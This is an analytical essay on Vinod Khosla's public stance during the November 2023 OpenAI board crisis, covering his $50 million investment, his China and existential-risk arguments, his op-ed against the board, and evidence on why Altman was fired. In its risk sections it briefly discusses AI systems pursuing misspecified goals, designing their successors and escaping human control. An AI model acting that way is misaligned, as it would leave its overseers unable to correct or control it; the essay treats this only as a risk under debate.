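# Vinod Khosla's public stance during the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

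## Khosla's stake in OpenAI and his views before the firing

Vinod Khosla is an American venture capitalist who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems in 1982 and started his own investment firm, Khosla Ventures, in 2004. According to Albergotti (2023), in *Vinod Khosla on how AI will ‘free humanity’*, Khosla became the first venture capitalist to back OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2019. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, Khosla publicly sided with Altman and blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism.

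Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes risks from advanced AI, and Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts that EA groups funded some of the early research on them. The gravest are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Two of OpenAI's directors had worked in the movement. Khosla had been commenting on AI risk for months before he said anything about those directors, and his firm had invested heavily in the company they controlled. Both facts matter in judging whether the crisis changed his mind or only gave his existing views a larger audience.

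### The board and the company beneath it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. It could pay investors a return up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

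The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, whose first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. Every investor signed an agreement that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI printed provisions like this in large purple boxes at the front of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

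Accounts of these terms often quote a blunter warning, that investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody can say what money will be for in a world with AGI. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes this from the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, but the company that OpenAI announced in 2019 was OpenAI LP, so the wording does not prove what Khosla's own papers contained. Another line in the LLC agreement does match, in substance, what OpenAI said in 2019 that all its investors had signed. That line, quoted by Not For Private Gain, a group that objected to OpenAI's later restructuring, states that the duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

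Investors had no vote on who sat on the board. This is normal where a charity owns a business. The Fletcher School at Tufts University explains that investors may take a share of the profits, but a seat or a vote would create a conflict of interest with the charity's purpose. The bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove members, and *Non-profit motives*, an article from the time of the crisis, describes the board as "answerable only to itself".

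In November 2023 the board had six members, so four votes made a majority. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever ran the company. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and McCauley had backgrounds in effective altruism. In 2019 the board had eight members, five of them from outside the company. One of the five was Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, whose charitable foundation had invested in OpenAI alongside Khosla Ventures. He left in March 2023, and Platformer judged that his departure had tilted the board away from corporate interests.

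### The $50 million bet

Khosla told Fortune in March 2026 that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had pledged $1 billion and then held it back because he wanted control, which left Altman looking for money elsewhere. Khosla added that he "wasn't privy" to the quarrels inside OpenAI. The terms of Khosla's investment are less open to dispute. According to Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI’s original VC bet*, Khosla Ventures paid $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. It was twice the size of any initial investment Khosla had made in the previous 40 years.

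He also wrote to apologise to his limited partners, the outside investors whose money the firm manages. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘He wanted to be CEO’*, reports him saying he had never sent such a letter with any other investment. In the letter, he told them he knew how "foolhardy" the deal looked and was making it anyway.

Other investors had the same doubts. Hoffman discussed OpenAI with his own venture firm, Greylock, and decided against investing its clients' money because OpenAI had no business model and no plan for reaching customers. He invested through his foundation instead, which he said was technically the first money in. Khosla told an audience in December 2023 that the company's unusual governance had made the investment "almost impossible to diligence" (Mathews, 2023, *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line*). Diligence is the checking of a company's books,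 contracts and prospects before investing.

Khosla explained his reasoning for the investment on 15 November 2023, two days before the firing, at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in San Francisco. Newcomer published the recording as *Two Titans on the Future of AI* (2023), with a machine-made transcript that has many errors but is clear enough on this point. Khosla said that a failed bet loses one times your money and a successful one returns 100 times, so you could place 50 such bets, lose 49 and still do fine. One success in 50 equal bets would return twice the total staked. At that payoff, an investor would break even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, leaving aside the years of waiting.

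OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would cap returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment, with lower multiples for later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported the same cap that July and said Khosla Ventures was in the first round. Under that cap, a $50 million investment could return at most $5 billion. Khosla used the $5 billion figure himself at the summit and said he was fine with the limit.

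His $50 million at a $1 billion valuation bought 5% of the company. If one treats that 5% as an ordinary share and ignores later investors, then at a company value of *V* the stake was worth

min(0.05 × *V*, $5 billion).

The cap starts to limit returns at a valuation of $100 billion, which OpenAI was close to in November 2023. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a commentary on the directors' legal duties, gives the valuation at the time as $80 billion to $90 billion. An undiluted 5% stake would have been worth $4 billion to $4.5 billion, or 80 to 90 times the original investment.

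In 2019 Khosla's firm risked $50 million for a chance at a profit of $4.95 billion. By the week of the firing, on the same assumptions, its stake was worth at least $4 billion on paper and could gain at most $1 billion more. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to quit unless Altman returned. Mathews wrote that without his return, venture investors "could have easily seen their shares of the company become worthless". Khosla's firm would then have lost its $50 million in cash, but some 80 or 90 times as much in expected wealth. The stake was also helping Khosla raise money. He confirmed at the summit that his firm had almost finished raising a new $3 billion fund, which Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023) describes as "boosted by an early stake in OpenAI".

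These figures are upper estimates, because 5% is the share that Khosla Ventures bought in 2019. OpenAI later raised billions of dollars from Microsoft and others, which normally dilutes earlier investors' stakes. The extent of that dilution by November 2023 is not public. Mathews described the stake as worth billions of dollars at the price of a share sale then in progress. If that is accurate, the stake was worth at least $2 billion, and the firm still held at least about 2.2% of OpenAI. How the gain would have been split between Khosla personally and his limited partners is also not public.

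The profit cap may not have been fixed. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects what is known about the cap, cites 2023 press reports that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. OpenAI eventually abolished the cap, and since the October 2025 restructuring all shareholders have owned the same ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But in November 2023 the cap was still in place, and $5 billion was the most Khosla's firm could count on from a complete success.

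Khosla has also given a geopolitical reason for the investment. He told Fortune in 2026 that the Chinese company Baidu had been recruiting engineers near Google's headquarters and that he had wanted "another AI effort in the West". He may have supplied this motive after the fact, but it is consistent with what he told Albergotti in March 2023, months before the crisis, when he said he had "always thought" of AI as a huge geopolitical issue.

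### China and the cost of slowing down

That interview appeared on 29 March 2023, the same month that an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in developing the most advanced AI systems. Khosla said that whoever won the technology race over the next 20 years would determine which political philosophy dominated the planet. He thought the stakes were "higher" than those of a war. He also expected that AI would be able to do 80% of all jobs in 25 years. Although he looked forward to a world in which nobody needs to work, he said that getting there "hurts people, hurts lives, destroys lives".

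Khosla discussed the letter in May with Bloomberg News, whose report Stars and Stripes (2023) carried in full. He said that China "can take many more risks, make many more errors" and that the United States must not slow down. "We need to win this race," he said. He was 80% sure that Musk, who had signed the letter, wanted a pause so that his own companies could catch up. Khosla could also be suspected of self-interest, since a pause would have held back OpenAI, in which he had made his largest initial investment. But people without a stake in OpenAI could reach the same conclusion. Prakash (2023), in *A top venture capitalist says China’s ability to take risks*, notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, opposed a six-month pause because he thought it would simply benefit China.

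Khosla's fullest statement of his position before the crisis is *What is at stake in this AI based techno-economic war*, an essay on the website of his firm, Khosla Ventures. The essay is undated, but he said at the summit that he had written a blog post on the subject a few weeks earlier. His argument depends on the claim that countries cannot verify compliance with an AI treaty as they can with one on nuclear weapons. He concluded that a global agreement would be unenforceable and that any restraint would bind only the West. He did not discuss whether governments could monitor AI development, for instance by tracking the large stocks of chips it requires, and anyone who thinks they could will reject his claim about verification.

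Khosla called the risks of AI "real" and wanted substantially more research and investment in safety technologies, but he objected to aggressive regulation and to slowing down AI development.

### Existential risk at the Cerebral Valley summit

Khosla wrote in the essay that "we may have to worry" about sentient AI destroying humanity, but that an asteroid strike was probably a larger risk, and China destroying the Western system a significantly larger one.

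He was harsher on stage on 15 November. Asked about existential risk, he said he was frustrated with academics "who have nothing to do but be academic". He said a sentient AI "going wild" in the next 10 or 15 years was about as likely as an asteroid hitting the Earth, and called such talk "nonsensical". He also dismissed someone whose name the transcript garbles as "Matt Stegmar", almost certainly Max Tegmark, the physicist whose Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter.

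Khosla offered no estimate of either probability and no argument for comparing them. His asteroid comparison also addressed only "sentient" AI. Researchers who worry about extinction mostly speak of loss of control, which requires an AI to be capable and have the wrong goals, but not to feel anything. The comparison does not address that possibility, although OpenAI's 2019 announcement, which named Khosla Ventures as an investor, listed "machines pursuing goals misspecified by their operator" among its concerns.

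Khosla's dismissal of extinction scenarios is odder still because he expected AI to become very powerful, which many others who dismiss them doubt. He told the same audience that nobody had seen anywhere near the limits of AI capability, and that GPT-5, the next model in OpenAI's series, would probably help design GPT-6, with an "exponential effect". The prospect of AI speeding up its own development is one of the main reasons others fear losing control of it. Khosla accepted that prospect, but he considered its effect on start-ups and which of them it would ruin.

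The risks Khosla did take seriously involved people using AI against other people. He had spent that morning at a meeting on AI security, discussing biological threats, and he called biological warfare and cyberattacks real dangers and falling behind China a larger one. Hoffman, who also spoke at the summit, agreed that it was better to focus on misuse, but he called the people who warn of existential risk "serious and earnest". He replied to them that AI should lower humanity's total risk, because it would help against pandemics, climate change and asteroids. Newcomer (2023), in *Cerebral Valley AI Summit 2*, identifies the strongest voice for caution as Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky, who was on OpenAI's board when Khosla invested, wanted red lines that would force companies to stop work on models they could not contain.

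Khosla's views on policy were more moderate than his language. At the end of October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included provisions for reporting and safety testing, and Khosla called it "okay". He had spent "plenty of time" in Washington arguing against rules that would slow American companies, and he was glad that much of the order took those arguments into account.

Khosla wanted to restrict open-source AI, a position many technologists opposed. He took credit for helping to start the open-source movement at Sun in the 1980s, but he was now "very much against" open-source AI because China could use whatever American developers gave away. He thought that slowing China by six months or a year by keeping models closed would be good for America. This position suited OpenAI, which kept its leading models closed, but it also followed from what he had been saying about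 China since March.

Khosla did not mention effective altruism in any of these interviews or in the essay. His complaints were about academics, philosophers and Musk. He did not mention OpenAI's directors either, even when Eric Newcomer, the journalist interviewing him at the summit, asked whether the nonprofit structure had worried him.

His answer included the remark usually quoted as "who freaking cares?" The transcript garbles the middle word, but the meaning is clear. Khosla said people get "hung up on structure", which he considered the wrong way to look at a company that might change the world. He recalled that Altman had made a reasonable proposal in 2018 or 2019 and that they had hardly negotiated. He called the investment "clearly a bet on Sam". Altman had described the same structure as a safeguard against himself, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think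 that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quoted that statement after Altman's return.

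## What Khosla said during the crisis of 17 to 22 November 2023

At noon on Friday 17 November, two days after Khosla's appearance at the summit, the board told Altman on a video call that he was fired. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but the directors gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours.

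*Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) quoted a memo that chief operating officer Brad Lightcap sent to staff on Saturday. Lightcap blamed "a breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board and ruled out malfeasance or anything related to safety practices. According to the weekend's press reports, collected in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023), Altman and Brockman were pitching a new company, while some of OpenAI's backers planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. Losing that computing power could have been fatal to OpenAI. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion to the company but had not necessarily delivered all of it, and Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*, doubted that OpenAI could carry on without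 Microsoft's support.

Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's offices on Sunday. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the next interim chief executive. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed Altman's dismissal, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, also signed and said he regretted his part. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter, but she did not name it.

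OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return late on Tuesday in San Francisco, and Gordon (2023) reported it early on 22 November, New York time. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Microsoft gained an observer seat the following week.

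### The promise to back Altman elsewhere

Khosla publicly sided with Altman within about a day. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, carried two of his posts on X. In one he called Altman "a once-in-a-generation CEO" and said it was an honour to work alongside him "wherever he is". In the other he wrote that Khosla Ventures wanted Altman back at OpenAI but "will back him in whatever he does next".

That promise gave Altman leverage over the directors, who had legal control of OpenAI but could not make its staff stay. On Saturday, an employee considering following Altman had to ask whether his new company could pay salaries and buy computing time. Khosla's firm had its new $3 billion fund almost ready, so his public commitment made a rival company more credible. It also assured other investors that they would not be investing alone. As the rival became more credible, the directors stood to lose more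 by holding out.

The promise also protected Khosla's firm. If Altman left for good, a share in his next company could make up some of the firm's loss on OpenAI. Microsoft's announcement on Sunday night removed that possibility. As Shontell pointed out, the venture investors could not fund a company led by Altman and Brockman if the two were working inside Microsoft. The staff could now leave for a rich employer, which strengthened their threat to the board. But Khosla Ventures would gain nothing if they left, so its best hope was for Altman to return to OpenAI.

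Shontell, writing on Monday, dated the post to late Sunday night, when Microsoft was about to supersede Khosla's offer. But De Vynck and colleagues had already quoted it in an article dated 18 November, and presented it as part of the investors' attempt to win Altman back by Saturday. The earlier date is more likely, so Khosla probably made the offer while a new company was still possible.

On Monday, 20 November, Khosla posted again, apparently in reply to Sutskever's apology. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, presented his wish to "forgive, forget and move on" as a response to Altman's reinstatement. The full post, which the article also reproduces, was written before the reinstatement and is less conciliatory. Khosla wished the rest of the board would follow Sutskever's example, and he asked whether the board meeting had been legal and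 whether the directors had received proper notice, but he did not identify any defect. The bylaws let the majority act without warning or a formal meeting if they consented in writing, so a lack of notice would not obviously have invalidated the decision.

In an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*, Khosla said he believed D'Angelo was unwilling to change his position. He expected "a smooth path" if D'Angelo changed sides, as Sutskever had, and "a multi-month legal battle" if he didn't. Two votes out of four would not have been a majority, so Khosla presumably expected Toner or McCauley to then give way too.

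He did not say who would bring the legal case. Tong, Hu and Godoy, in *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing*, reported that some investors were working with legal advisers, citing unnamed sources. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, listed Khosla Ventures among the firms whose investments were in doubt, but did not name it as one of those considering a suit. Bloomberg named the firm among those pressing for Altman's return, but there is no record that it planned to sue.

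### Boards and founders in the op-ed

Khosla made his fullest argument in "OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence", an op-ed for The Information, a technology news site. He wrote of "the weekend drama", and the photo caption called Altman the "former CEO", so the article almost certainly appeared on Monday or Tuesday, before the settlement. It added to the pressure on a board that had not yet given in. Only the first two paragraphs are free to read, so the later passages come from the longer excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*, which marks one omission.

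The Information disclosed that Khosla Ventures was an investor in OpenAI, and Khosla said so himself in the article's first sentence. Some Slashdot readers dismissed the article as a rich man protecting his returns, while another replied that a profit motive "doesn't make him wrong". The reply was more logical, because Khosla's motive is not evidence that any step in his argument is false. Someone with billions of dollars at risk does have a reason to leave out inconvenient steps, so it is worth checking whether Khosla did.

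"The wrong boards can damage companies," Khosla wrote, adding that a title such as Director of Strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology could give "a false sense of understanding" of entrepreneurial innovation. Helen Toner held that title, though he did not name her. He then blamed the board members' "religion" of effective altruism "and its misapplication". De Vynck and colleagues had made a similar comparison two days earlier, writing of a "near-religious movement" to keep AI under human control. At that point the board had not publicly given any such motive.

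The week's events support what Khosla said about the damage. The board's decision nearly made OpenAI lose its entire staff and put at risk a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. But the damage alone doesn't show that the board was wrong, because its directors were responsible for OpenAI's mission rather than for the company's value, which directors usually have to protect in the businesses Khosla invests in. A charity's board can in principle be right to harm a business it owns, for instance if the business has become dangerous, and Khosla's firm had signed papers that allowed for this.

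His criticism can also be applied to the board of a charity. If such a board drives its staff to Microsoft, it loses control of the technology it was meant to supervise and fails both its mission and its investors. Its directors therefore need to understand what keeps a company's staff together. OpenAI's board did badly by this standard, because it did not explain its decision to employees and seems not to have expected them to revolt.

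Toner's job title does little to explain that failure, because three of the four directors who remained after the dismissal came from the technology industry. One of them, D'Angelo, had been Facebook's first chief technology officer. In print, Khosla singled out Toner, the only policy researcher, yet he told Bloomberg that D'Angelo was the director standing in the way. A board with a public mission might reasonably want a policy researcher's knowledge, even if she has never built a company.

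In a profile published by The Information on 1 December and quoted by Mathews, Khosla acknowledged that he had made a mistake by investing without considering that the nonprofit board, not Altman, had the final say over the business. He said he had been close enough to Altman to assume "there wasn't the risk of something like this".

Khosla next argued that founders should lead. The best companies, he wrote, have founders who "put everything on the line", and "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones". He gave no figures, and looking only at the best companies is a poor test of the rule because it leaves out the founder-led companies that failed. A Slashdot reader brought up Adam Neumann, whose office-rental company WeWork collapsed after enormous investment from SoftBank.

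The rule makes sense for a venture capitalist, since one great success can pay for many failures and he can lose no more than his stake on a bad founder. But if a bad founder runs a company whose product could do widespread harm, people who never invested will suffer much of that harm, and their losses have no such limit. Even if good founders outweigh bad ones on average, a board still has to decide which kind it has. OpenAI's directors had concluded that they could not trust what Altman told them, and a general preference for founders would not show that they were mistaken.

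The rule that founders should lead is also hard to apply to OpenAI. Altman and Sutskever, who voted to remove him, were two of its several founders, so the rule does not settle which of them should prevail. Altman also had not risked everything in the usual financial sense, since he held no equity in the company, an arrangement that Mollman described as deliberate.

The staff letter is better evidence for Khosla's position than anything he wrote about founders in general. About 97% of the people who worked for Altman threatened to leave unless he returned. Some of them were also about to sell shares in the $86 billion deal, which was unlikely to go ahead without him, so the letter reflects more than loyalty. It still shows that Altman was extremely hard to replace, and any board, whatever its mission, would have had to take that into account.

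### The steam engine and the cost of delay

Khosla compared AI with the steam engine and the internal combustion engine. Before these engines, he wrote, people had only passive aids such as levers and pulleys. Engines burned fuel to multiply what human muscle could do, and AI would similarly multiply expertise and knowledge. He wrote that this would bring "free doctors for everyone and near free tutors for every child on the planet".

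This is a reasonable account of the possible benefits, and it explains why Khosla considered delay a moral matter. If a technology will save lives, people die while they wait for it. Critics of cautious policies often make this point. Cautious people sometimes forget it because the victims of a delay are harder to identify than the victims of an accident.

The analogy is less useful as evidence about danger. Engines do not form plans or design their successors, whereas Khosla himself expected AI models to help design theirs. Engines have also done harm. Exploding boilers killed so many steamboat passengers that the US Congress passed safety laws in 1838 and 1852, and burning coal and oil has warmed the climate, which few people foresaw when the engines were new. The engines were still worth having, but their history supports safety rules as much as it supports haste.

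It is also unclear how much delay the board caused. According to the headline, it "set back" the promise of AI, but in the text Khosla wrote only that it "could have". If Altman had not returned, much of his team would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, and Google and Anthropic would have kept developing their own models. Losing a few months at one company is a real harm, but a much smaller one than losing free doctors for everyone.

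### The asteroid comparison

Khosla put sentient AI destroying the world and an asteroid hitting the Earth among the "vanishingly small" risks, though he did not explicitly repeat his claim at the summit that AI and asteroids were equally likely to destroy the world. He also dismissed "academic talk of nonsensical existential risk". He considered biological warfare by America's adversaries a medium risk, and described the risks from a technologically superior China, cyberwars, and persuasive AI that manipulates voters as "large and looming".

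A ranking like this has to combine how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. A list ordered by likelihood alone will always put cyberattacks above extinction, because cyberattacks happen all the time and extinction can happen only once. One simple way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill.

For asteroids there is a published figure. In *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million per century. For AI, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, the month before the op-ed, and published the results the following January. They asked some of them how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe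 loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%. With a world population of 8 billion, the expected losses over a century are:

| | Probability | Expected number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 0.0001% | 8,000 |
| AI, by the researchers' median | 5% | 400 million |

The AI figure is 50,000 times larger. It overstates deaths, because the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. The periods also differ, because Khosla had spoken about the next 10 or 15 years at the summit. If only a hundredth of the researchers' 5% fell within the first 15 years, the AI risk would be 0.05%, compared with 0.000015% for asteroids over the same period. The AI risk would still be more than 3,000 times larger.

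Khosla's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on his own probability for AI, and neither the free paragraphs nor Slashdot's excerpt contains an argument for that probability. The survey question also did not mention sentience, so he could be right about sentient AI even if the researchers are right about AI in general.

He would have good reason to distrust the survey. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact by counting craters and tracking asteroids, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to work out a rate. Researchers who build AI systems have no proven skill at forecasting how those systems will affect society, and most of those whom Grace and colleagues invited did not reply. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. The researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more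 cheaply than people by 2047. For the similar question of when every occupation would be fully automatable, the date was 2116, 69 years later.

Newer warnings, like the survey, are judgements rather than measurements. This is true even of Paul Christiano's, though he has studied the problem far more closely than Khosla has. According to AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control*, Christiano, a US government adviser who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

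However, weak evidence for 5% doesn't justify a figure as low as one in a million. Someone who gives the researchers' median only a 1% chance of being about right, and otherwise assumes no risk, still gets a probability of 0.05%, which is 500 times the asteroid figure. To match the asteroid figure, they would have to give the researchers only a one in 50,000 chance of being right. Khosla could object that this method gives weight to any frightening claim with a number attached. That objection is fair when nothing else supports the claim, but many of the people who build these systems share this worry and have given reasons for it.

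By the same arithmetic, if AI doctors would save a million lives a year, a figure used here only for illustration, a one-year delay would save at least as many lives as it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least one in 8,000. If the total risk is one in a million, no delay could lower it that much. If the risk is 5%, the delay would need to remove only one four-hundredth of it. But Khosla could accept the researchers' 5% and still object to slowing down OpenAI, arguing that a pause at one company would remove none of the risk while its competitors, in China and elsewhere, kept going.

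## What is known about why the board acted

When Khosla blamed effective altruism for the firing, the directors had given no public reason except Altman's lack of candour. Later evidence confirms that two of them had ties to the movement and that the board handled the dismissal badly. There is much less evidence for Khosla's central claim that those ties caused the decision.

### What OpenAI said in November 2023

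In OpenAI's announcement on 17 November, the board said Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". It did not mention a dangerous product or a dispute over safety. The directors knew their own reasons best, but people who have just fired a chief executive also have legal reasons to say little. Later evidence makes it hard to believe their claim that the decision followed "a deliberative review process".

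Brad Lightcap's memo to staff the next day went further by ruling out safety as a reason. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) reproduces it in full. Lightcap was not a director, and he wrote that the firing "took us all by surprise". He was relying on conversations between executives and the board over the previous day. He also had to reassure customers and hundreds of worried employees, and ruling out a safety scandal helped. His memo is fair evidence of what the directors told management, but weaker evidence of what they thought.

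Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* quotes OpenAI as also having said, before the firing, that "none of their board members are effective altruists". That might be literally true if no director used the label, but it was misleading. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of effective altruism's main organisations. Obsolete also found 87 mentions of Toner's name and 24 of McCauley's on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

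### The dispute over Adam D'Angelo

The news site Semafor counted D'Angelo as a third director with "deep ties" to effective altruism (EA). It noted that he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Semafor also said he had repeated EA concerns about AI, but gave no examples. Obsolete replied that none of the long-standing EA members it had asked considered D'Angelo one of them, and that his name had never come up on the movement's forum. This doesn't prove Semafor wrong, because he could share the movement's beliefs without being known in it. But Semafor relied mainly on his business dealings with a donor, which are poor evidence of "deep ties".

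D'Angelo's position matters because Toner and McCauley could not remove Altman without his vote and Sutskever's.

Semafor described Sutskever's views on AI as "generally sympathetic" to effective altruism, and he led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. But fear of extinction does not distinguish Altman from the people who fired him. In May 2023, Altman, Sutskever, D'Angelo and Murati all signed a public statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority.

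### The law firm's review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI released a summary in March 2024 but did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024).

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the decision resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, and not from worries about OpenAI's finances, how fast it was developing AI, or whether its products were safe and secure. This is the most direct evidence against Khosla's account, because directors who removed Altman out of fear of AI would presumably have objected to what he was building or how fast.

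The committee that hired the lawyers had an interest in the outcome. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and they had reason to want the matter closed. It would have been awkward for the company if the lawyers had found that the old board acted on fears about safety, or that the chief executive was a liar. Without the report, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed what they heard.

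Yet parts of the summary favour the directors whom Taylor and Summers had replaced. WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November had accurately stated its reasons, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith. The lawyers also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board may have good grounds to dismiss someone even when it is not obliged to.

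### Toner's and McCauley's accounts

Toner said soon after the crisis that the decision had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" (Gizmodo, *The Old OpenAI Board*). In December 2023 she told The Wall Street Journal that the company had tried to intimidate her into restoring Altman (Fortune, 2023).

Helen Toner gave details in May 2024 on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a post that examines her claims one by one, quotes her as saying that Altman had withheld information for years and was "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how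 well those processes worked.

Her complaint about safety processes is compatible with WilmerHale's finding, because a director who has no particular fear about a product can still object that the chief executive is misinforming her about how the company checks its products.

The same month, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's experiment in governing itself, but had since concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make profits. They also accused Altman of fostering a "toxic culture of lying". Taylor's new board rejected that charge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, but agreed that AI needs effective regulation, according to The Star's *OpenAI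 responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

Both women had taken part in the decision, and neither held equity in OpenAI. But they had lost their seats, taken much of the public blame and been accused of acting on ideology, so they had an obvious reason to present the firing as a sober judgement about a dishonest executive, whether or not it was one.

Other insiders had reasons to keep quiet. Fortune (2024) quoted Jacob Hilton, a former employee, as saying he had signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI to avoid losing equity he had already earned. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that the provision should not have existed.

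### Sutskever's memo and deposition

Sutskever's memo is better evidence than these later accounts because he wrote it before the firing, when nobody had yet accused the board of anything. He answered questions about it under oath on 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The published *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* covers part of that session.

Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another on the first page of the 52-page memo. He sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He believed the board should fire Altman. He testified that he had been considering this for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with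 Sam". The balance of the board changed when Hoffman and two other directors left during 2023.

Sutskever wrote the memo because the outside directors asked for it. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who wanted to know whether Sutskever had screenshots. If Sutskever remembered correctly, D'Angelo, the outside director with the weakest connection to effective altruism, was gathering the evidence.

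The evidence was weaker than its 52 pages might suggest, because most or all of the screenshots came from Murati and Sutskever had not checked her stories with the other people involved. He wrote, for example, that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up programme he used to run, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although he had not learned any facts that changed his view of Altman on the point in question.

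Sutskever had conflicting interests. He had voted to fire Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return. By 2025 he ran a competing laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. None of this seems to give him a reason to invent complaints about management to hide a philosophical motive.

If the evidence against Altman was weak, the board's decision may have been unwise or unfair. But directors who believed he was a liar had enough reason to act even if they were wrong, so the strength of the evidence matters less for explaining the decision.

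### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. He accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose, and Quartz (2026) listed the remaining claims as unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. None of these required the jury to decide why the board had fired Altman, but Altman's honesty became a major theme. The judge said that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, so the trial could do little to establish what the directors believed about that risk.

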